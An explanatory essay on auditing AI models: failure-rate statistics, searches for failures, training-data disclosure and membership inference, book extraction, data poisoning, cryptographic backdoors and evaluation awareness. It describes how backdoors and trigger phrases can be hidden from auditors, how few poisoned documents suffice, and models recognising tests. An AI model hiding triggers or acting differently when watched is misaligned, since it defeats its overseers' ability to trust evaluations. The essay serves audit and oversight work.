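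If an auditor compares only two models' overall scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores must typically differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Tests that use pairs of résumés differing only in the applicant's name should benefit in the same way, although Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers.

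Different prompts can also overlap. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions in the same group:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j$$

Here *d* is a question's score minus the average, and the sum runs over every pair of questions *i* and *j* in the same group. If their scores tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. A hiring audit that reuses a few dozen names or job descriptions needs the same correction.

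### When the tests differ from real use

These calculations apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If the auditor's 10,000 applications were tidy résumés in standard English, the 0.03% bound does not cover applicants who paste in badly scanned text or write in another language. A failure tied to a hidden trigger phrase might almost never occur in the tests, yet anyone who knows the phrase could cause it every time.

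Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior "because of their gender". Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in 7 million. For a version that said "on account of their gender" and made other small changes, it was about one in 700. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, and estimates as low as one in 7 million are rough. But testing only the original would have missed a risk that other users could easily encounter.

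An auditor can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used an LLM judge to measure how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred. After release, they repeated the measurement on the new model's real conversations.

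The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In the worst error, the simulation predicted that a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the live service, which better engineering could reduce.

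Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversation logs. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough to be useful, but even with realistic inputs, a small sample can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

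### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test in which nothing fails can still contain near-failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict what would happen with many more prompts. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Then they take the ten highest values, fit a line to them on a transformed scale, and extend the line. The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. In this case it suggests that

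$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, and the data determine the constants *C* and *β*. The invented numbers below show the pattern.

| Number of prompts | Expected elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100,000,000 (10⁻⁸) |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) |
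| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) |

The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. An auditor who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 tested prompts would probably see no failures, but could still forecast that one prompt in 100,000 would fail 10% of the time.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on Claude models, mostly with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

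Most of these checks measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes much more computation. They also relied on the assumption that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution. The method therefore helps when a model will receive many more prompts in use than in testing, but not when those prompts are of a different kind.

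Angell and colleagues measure small failure probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs, but their method requires access to the model's weights. They use importance sampling, in which they alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

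*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only black-box access to estimate how often a model behaves wastefully, such as by giving extremely long answers. The method reaches these rare cases in stages. A program might generate random prompts, keep the 10% that produce the longest answers, create variations that produce answers at least as long, and again keep the top 10%. If 30% of the prompts produce answers over the chosen length after three such rounds, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

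The method produced estimates with as few as 200 calls, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the program builds its prompts from a mathematical rule for combining tokens, which does not resemble how people write. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating failure rates in real use.

### Searching for failures directly

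An auditor who only wants to know whether a failure is possible can search for one. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early program for this, called ARCA. The auditor writes a formula that scores how well a prompt and answer match the unwanted behavior, such as a harmless prompt about a celebrity followed by an insult. ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the answer. It uses the model's internal calculations to pick promising replacements, scores those exactly, and keeps the best. It stops when the model would give that answer under greedy decoding and the score is high enough, or when it runs out of attempts.

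ARCA found hundreds of prompts that made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce toxic statements about celebrities. Each prompt proves that the failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Some were strings that hardly anyone would type, such as "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued in English. A search can also find nothing because it covered the wrong prompts or got stuck. Jones and colleagues (2025) warn that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others that do matter.

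An unsuccessful search can be good evidence of safety if the auditor knows how well the search works. Kaur gives the example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. But if the search instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure raises those odds by only 50%. Many studies report only how often an attack succeeds against unsafe models, and that figure is the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an auditor would have to try the search on models already known to be safe or unsafe, which is difficult when the failure is very rare.

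Ideally, a search would produce failures in the same proportions as the model does, so that the auditor could study the most common ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects failures by ordinary sampling and then trains a copy of the model on them. The baseline needs some failures to train on, so it is least useful where ordinary sampling finds none.

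### Choosing the most informative queries

For some audit questions, choosing the inputs well can save most of the calls. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present BAFA, a program that estimates how much better a model works for one group of people than for another. The measure is a difference in AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. BAFA works in rounds:

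1. It sends the model a small, balanced set of texts and records the scores.
2. It trains two small language models to reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two.
3. It finds the texts on which the two small models disagree most and sends those to the audited model.
4. It repeats the training with the new scores, and stops when the range is narrow enough.

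The table shows how many queries the program needed on average to bring its error below a given level, compared with random sampling balanced across the groups.

| Task | Target error in AUC gap | BAFA | Balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Guessing professions from biographies (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

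The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a model that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with a much smaller gap, the method cut the number of queries by a factor of five at the stricter target and saved less than a third of them at the looser one. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect a 41-fold saving on an ordinary service.

Unlike the zero-failure bound, BAFA estimates a gap between groups over a fixed pool of about 50,000 texts with known correct answers, so it can't rule out a rare failure outside that pool. Both pools come from public datasets, so GPT-4.1-mini may have seen some of the biographies during training, and an outside auditor can't check this directly.

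## What can an auditor find out about undisclosed training data?

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. If GPT-4.1-mini's training data included some of the biographies in that last test, the model may have recalled those people's professions instead of guessing them. The measured gap between groups would then be a poor guide to how the model treats people who weren't in its training data.

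Auditors have other reasons to ask what a model learned from. A novelist may claim that a company used her book without permission, or a patient may claim that it used his medical history. If the screening service favours men for engineering jobs, its operator may want to know whether the bias comes from the training texts. Someone may also have planted documents on the web to make any model trained on them misbehave.

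The novelist needs to know about only one document, while an auditor looking for the source of a bias needs to know the overall mix of texts. To rule out planted documents, an auditor would have to examine every document in the training data.

### What developers disclose

Most developers publish little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored 13 companies for openness on a 100-point scale. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Part of the fall may be due to stricter scoring on several indicators that year (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored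 32 and 26.

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content, using an official template. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

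Companies were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online index from the same project, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models whose summaries seemed to be missing. Smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the best grades. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

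The table shows how OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers some questions an auditor might ask.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Which large public datasets? | Common Crawl (no version given) |
| Which private datasets? | None named |
| Which websites did it crawl? | Categories only, such as legal and government resources |
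| When did it collect the crawled data? | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Which models wrote synthetic data? | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, issued in dated versions. If OpenAI had listed the versions it used, an author could check whether her page was in them, although she wouldn't know whether OpenAI had filtered it out. The 2013 start date presumably covers pages that someone else collected, since OpenAI didn't exist until 2015.

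OpenAI's vagueness about websites is typical. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the sites it crawled. The official guidance is somewhat unclear about whether providers must do so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a list of the top 10% of scraped domains, but the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the domains in "summarised narrative form", with a footnote that also refers to a list.

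Even a perfect summary would not settle the novelist's claim, because the European Commission does not require developers to identify individual works. The AI Office will not check whether a company used particular content either. The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given website, but this is voluntary, and the answer would cover a whole website rather than a single document.

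California's law, AB 2013, has similar limits. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out that the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

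OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups the data for all the company's systems into a few broad sources and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) found Anthropic's summary more structured and expects smaller developers to copy these first summaries.

xAI is trying to overturn the law. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, and that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general facts and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. A judge refused in March to suspend the law, and a federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later. The duty to publish remains in force meanwhile. If California is right that these summaries are too general to expose a secret,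 they are probably also too general to show whether a company used a particular book.

Asking the company hasn't worked well. Researchers at two California universities used a state privacy law to ask companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for the personal data they held. None of the replies addressed the request about AI training, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports. An outsider who wants to know whether a document was in the training data therefore has to look for traces of it in the model.

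### Scoring a text for signs of training

Membership inference is a test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training makes the model's predictions fit the training texts, so a model should find those texts somewhat easier to predict than similar texts it has never seen. The usual test has four steps:

1. The auditor computes a score for the text, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to each of its tokens.
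2. The auditor runs the same calculation on some texts known to be in the training data and some known to be absent, and chooses a threshold between the two groups.
3. If the suspect text scores above the threshold, the auditor counts it as a member of the training data.
4. The known texts also supply the error rates. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake.

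*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such tests, writes the decision as

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *s* is the score of text *x*, λ is the threshold, and 1 means that the text is a member.

A flag is not proof, and its value depends heavily on the false positive rate. Suppose an auditor believes, before any test, that there is a 10% chance that a company used a certain book. The test flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. Out of 1,000 books like this one, the company would have used 100, and the test would flag 10 of those. It would also flag 9 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged book was used is then

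$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = \frac{10}{19} \approx 53\%$$

The table repeats the calculation with other false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Chance that a flagged book was used |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags members and non-members equally often, so a flag gives the auditor no new information. An auditor who doesn't know the false positive rate can't tell which row applies, and so can't turn a flag into a probability of membership.

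### Why the false positive rate is so hard to know

To measure that rate, the auditor needs texts that resemble the suspect one but were certainly absent from the training data. Hardly any exist for a closed model, because almost anything on the public web before the model's cut-off date could be in the data, and the developer won't release a list of what the data contains.

A common shortcut is to compare suspected training texts with texts written after the cut-off, which the model can't have seen. But newer texts also mention newer people, products and events. A 2026 résumé that lists software released that spring will be harder for the model to predict than a 2023 résumé, even if the model was trained on neither. The auditor then mistakes a difference in dates for evidence that the older résumé was in the training data.

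In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2025), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr wrote simple programs that guessed whether a text was in a model's training data without consulting the model, using clues such as dates and typical wording. On several standard test sets, these programs did better than the published membership tests. A high score on such a test set is therefore no evidence that a method can detect whether a model was trained on a text.

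*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing the comparison texts more carefully after training can't fix the problem. The auditor would have to know how the suspect text would have scored if the model had been trained without it, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out. A developer could help by setting some texts aside at random before training. For a closed model, though, the auditor would have to trust that those texts stayed out of the training data.

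Researchers who train their own models don't have this problem, so their results indicate how much signal there is to find. The most thorough attempt I know of at this scale is *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

Hayes and colleagues trained many copies of a model on different random halves of a dataset, so that each text was in the training data of only some copies, and then compared how the copies scored it. With models of up to a billion weights, the AUC for detecting whether a text had been used in training stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings (guessing would give 0.5). An outside auditor of a commercial model will probably do worse, because they can't train dozens of copies of it.

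The signal is weak partly because developers usually train a model on each text only about once. It is also hard to draw a clear line between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't. A news story may be absent from the data while twenty near-copies are present. If a test flags that story, the result counts as an error under the definition of membership, even though the model learned nearly the same text.

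When the concern is privacy, it may be better to test for information about a person than for a single document. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, point out that a model can piece together knowledge of a person from scattered mentions without memorising any one text. They propose testing whether the training data included information about a given person or organisation by prompting the model with a few clues and analysing what it writes. A patient worried about his medical history might care more about whether the data included information about him than about whether it included a particular web page.

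### A test that needs only the model's text

Most membership tests need log-probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses only the tokens a model outputs and assesses a whole dataset at once. It relies on the effect of placing a few similar documents before a text. These should make the text's next words easier for the model to guess if the text is new to it, but are more likely to distract the model if it has memorised the text.

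The method works like this:

1. For each document, software finds the three most similar documents in the same dataset and takes 100 tokens from each as context.
2. It picks 16 positions in the document, choosing tokens that also appear in the context in the same order.
3. At each position, the model receives the document up to that point and predicts the next token, once with the context in front and once without.
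4. The software counts the positions where the context turned a wrong prediction into a right one, and those where it did the reverse.

The score is the share of changed predictions that the context made worse:

$$S = \frac{\text{hurt}}{\text{hurt} + \text{helped}}$$

In one example with a small open model, the context made 11 predictions worse and 2 better for a patent from the training data, giving a score of 0.85. For a patent from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen, it made 1 prediction worse and 10 better, giving a score of 0.09.

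Only about a tenth of positions change, so testing positions at random wastes most of the calls. Choosing them as in step 2 gave the same accuracy with about a third of the calls. A test of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 calls.

On 11 open models with known training data, the new method distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. Three earlier methods that also use only text scored between 0.56 and 0.73, and the best method using log-probabilities scored 0.96. For single documents, the new method's AUC was about 0.74, so it would be much less useful to the novelist than to someone asking about a whole archive.

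These figures have the date problem too, since the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a difference in date or subject wouldn't easily explain why relevant context makes predictions worse. Their defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a prediction can only get worse if it was right to begin with, so an easy text the model had never seen could also score highly. The 0.95 is good evidence that the method separates these datasets, but weaker evidence that it would raise few false alarms on others.

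The method did poorly on the five commercial models the researchers tried: Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For Kimi and the two DeepSeek models, datasets they had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. The Claude models mostly replied as a chatbot would instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions, so their results were unusable.

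MMLU, the general knowledge test, scored no higher than the 2026 datasets on any of the five models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models weren't trained on it. The researchers' explanation is that strong models already predict such familiar text almost perfectly, so the score depends on the few predictions that can still change. The detection method may therefore become less sensitive as models improve.

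It also depends on prefill, which lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Some providers have withdrawn this feature for newer models. Lau and colleagues call their commercial results exploratory and say that black-box evidence alone can't prove that a company used specific data.

### Stronger evidence of use

Someone who plans ahead can create the missing comparison texts. Before publishing a web page, the novelist could generate 1,000 random codes, pick one at random to put on the page, and keep the other 999 secret. After a new model comes out, she compares the probabilities it gives to all 1,000. If the company didn't train on her page, the published code is no different from the rest, so it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability. She knows this false positive rate because she created the comparison texts herself. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend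 designs of this kind.

However, she must do this before the company collects the page, and a code that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace. She also needs log-probabilities or some substitute for them.

The same idea can reveal whether a model was trained on a benchmark's test questions, which is called contamination. Many benchmarks are published with their questions in one particular order, although any order would do. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2024) compares the probability that a model gives to the questions in their published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. If the model was not trained on the published file, the published order should not be systematically more probable. If it is much more probable, the auditor can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. But the test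 would miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training or trained on reworded ones.

An auditor who has made no preparations could try to extract training text from the model. A model won't reproduce several pages of a novel word for word by chance, so a long exact match is close to proof that the text was in the training data, provided the model can't search the web. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered in long, nearly exact passages.

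| Model | Share recovered | Safeguards bypassed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so this isn't a fair ranking. GPT-4.1's low figure doesn't show that OpenAI used less of the book, because the model eventually refused to continue. The book is also one of the most copied in the world, and a model is far more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its data. A little-known novelist would probably recover nothing, even if their book had appeared once in the data.

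Extracting text from a model doesn't show where the company got it. The company could have bought the book, taken it from a pirate library, or picked it up in pieces from fan sites, and the model's output might be the same in each case. If the legal claim depends on how the company got the text, the auditor would still need the company's records.

### When the training data is public

For a few models, an auditor can search the training data directly instead of inferring what it contains. *OLMo-Detect* uses OLMo 2, an open model, as its benchmark because the model's developers released the data from every stage of training. *OLMo-Detect* identifies only OLMo 2 and its successor, OLMo 3, as having complete training data available. For Pythia, another well-known open model, only the data from the first stage is available. With a complete dataset, the novelist could search for a sentence from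 her book and find out for certain whether it was included.

The developers of OLMo also offer a tool for working back from an answer to the training data, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025). Within seconds, it finds long stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If the model made a false claim about a job applicant's former employer, an auditor could check whether the same words appeared in a training document. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have learned the claim from other documents that word it differently.

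Open data has also shown that contamination easily gets past the usual filters, which look for matching strings of words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched OLMo 3's training data by meaning as well as by wording, and found equivalents of 78% of the problems in a set from the programming site Codeforces and exact copies of 50% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. It also found that training on reworded versions of test questions raised scores on the test. Nobody outside the companies can run this search on a closed model's training data, but there is little reason to assume that data is less contaminated.

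### What a complete list would still miss

If a company handed over all its training data, an auditor could answer the novelist and check the biographies. The auditor might still be unable to find the cause of a particular behaviour, because the cause may not be visible in the texts.

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that never mentions it. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, so an auditor who read every line of the remaining data would have found only numbers. They then trained a second model on that data. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed from one model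 to another in a similar way.

The effect appeared when the two models had started from the same or very similar weights, and mostly disappeared when they hadn't. A useful disclosure therefore identifies which model wrote the synthetic data and how it is related to the new one. The European template calls for the names of such models if they are on the market. OpenAI named three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but did not name the specialised models that also supplied data. It stated that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a previous model, which makes this kind of transfer less likely.

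Planted documents are visible in principle, but very few may be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size respond to the phrase with meaningless text, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, these documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

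An auditor who read a sample of the data would be unlikely to find the 250 documents. If that model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. An auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would need to read about 3 million for a 95% chance. Software could scan the whole collection for oddities and might well have caught these documents, since they contained obvious gibberish, but a careful attacker would write something less conspicuous.

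The experiment involved a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the same number of documents might not produce a more complicated one or work on much larger models. But the poisoned models wrote normally whenever the trigger phrase was absent, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem too.

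## Can a model pass its tests and still behave differently in use?

An auditor can test a model's outputs on only a finite set of inputs, and many possible models would give the same answers on those inputs but differ on others. Hidden trigger phrases are an extreme case of this limit.

Suppose there were only ten possible job applications and an auditor had tested seven. The service could shortlist or reject each of the other three, so eight (2³) decision rules would fit the results. In practice, the untested applications always vastly outnumber the tested ones.

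Auditors still have good reason to generalise from a sample, because trained models usually treat similar inputs in similar ways. A model that handled 10,000 ordinary résumés sensibly will probably handle the next one sensibly too. That reasoning fails if somebody has deliberately made the model treat certain inputs differently, or if the model responds to some difference between tests and real use.

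### A key that random testing won't find

Imagine a screening model that makes sensible decisions unless an application contains one particular 128-bit key, a string of 128 ones and zeros. If the key appears, the model shortlists the applicant regardless of the résumé. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If an auditor puts a random key in each of *n* test applications, then

$$\text{chance of finding the key} \le \frac{n}{2^{128}}$$

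A billion tests per second for 13.8 billion years, the age of the universe, would come to about 4.4 × 10²⁶ tests. The chance that any of them contained the right key would be about one in 780 billion.

The usual bound on rare failures would still be correct for random applications, but not for those from people who hold the key. The auditor's best option is to look for some sign of the key in the weights, and whether they can find one depends on how well someone has hidden it.

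### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

A backdoor is a hidden way of changing a model's output that only someone with secret knowledge can use. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest developer could hide one so well that no practical test would reveal it. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a model to approve loans. For a fee, the company could then secretly tell customers how to guarantee approval by making a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

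They proved two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

| Auditor's access | Assumption | Models covered | What no efficient program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | One-way functions exist | Any classifier, however its developer trained it | Tell the backdoored model from the original |
| Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | A simple network whose first layer is random and never trained | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one |

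A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and several encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers are based on them. "Efficient" means that a program's running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find either kind of backdoor.

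The first result is broader. An auditor cannot find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from someone reading the weights, so such an auditor might notice that something was wrong without being able to trigger it.

The second result is stronger, because the weights themselves look like those of an honestly trained model, but it covers far fewer models. The developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof applies only if those random numbers stay in the finished network. Language models start from random weights too, but training adjusts them throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that, and called their construction a proof of concept. They also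 gave a version for another simple network, under a different assumption.

The theorem therefore supports the conclusion that auditors with only black-box access can't rule out a backdoor added by a skilled and dishonest developer, however many queries they send. A service that answers only "shortlist" or "reject" is in effect a classifier, although the paper deals with numerical inputs rather than text. The theorem does not show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable to someone with the weights, or give any reason to think that a particular developer has planted one.

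A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers attackers who can only add examples to the training data. The model learns the backdoor only from the labels on these examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If training can teach the model to recognise triggers, an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and get another model that recognises them. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

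Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule helps after an attack, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block new ones. It helps much less before the first incident, because the auditor has no triggers to learn from. Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing the rule, not to discovering that a backdoor exists, and it excludes backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights.

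### Telling a test from real use

A model can also behave differently in tests without anyone planting a trigger. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy and self-contained, while real users make typing errors, change their minds and refer to earlier messages. If the model responds to these differences, the test setting works like a trigger, and more tests of the same kind won't show how the model behaves in real use.

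Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The term doesn't imply consciousness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, writing that it has recognised one, and acting differently as a result. People often merge these, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

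The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was meant to complete a practical task or to measure a model's performance. The model's score for that record was the share of its answers that indicated a test.

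The AUC (0.5 for guessing) ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best. All of these models now have successors, which may well score higher.

The method has some biases. A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUC by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the questions separately for each model. For every model, real conversations also scored as more like real use when Claude had written the answers than when GPT or Gemini had. Which model wrote the answers explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change some rankings.

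Asking a model about tests can also make it more likely to suspect one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the question raises suspicion equally for every record, but it can change if the effect is uneven. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

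An auditor with white-box access can look for recognition without asking. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, one of each pair addressed to a model talking to a real user and the other to a model talking to an evaluator. They recorded the model's activations *a* for each prompt and averaged the differences:

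$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{user}} - a_i^{\text{evaluator}}\right)$$

The list *v* acts as a probe. For a new prompt, software multiplies the activations by *v* entry by entry and adds the products. A low total means the activations look more like those for an evaluator. In all six open-weight models tested, the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7.

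That figure comes from the best layer of each model, and at some layers the probe did worse than chance. The benchmark questions also differed from the real conversations in subject and style, so the probe may have partly detected those differences. A probe that detects only honesty questions would be less useful on other tests, though an auditor might not care which cue a model uses.

Anthropic has used a different method, which translates a model's activations into readable text. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found signs that the model recognized a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of tests of destructive actions in coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share, so false positives were rare.

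### Writing that it is a test

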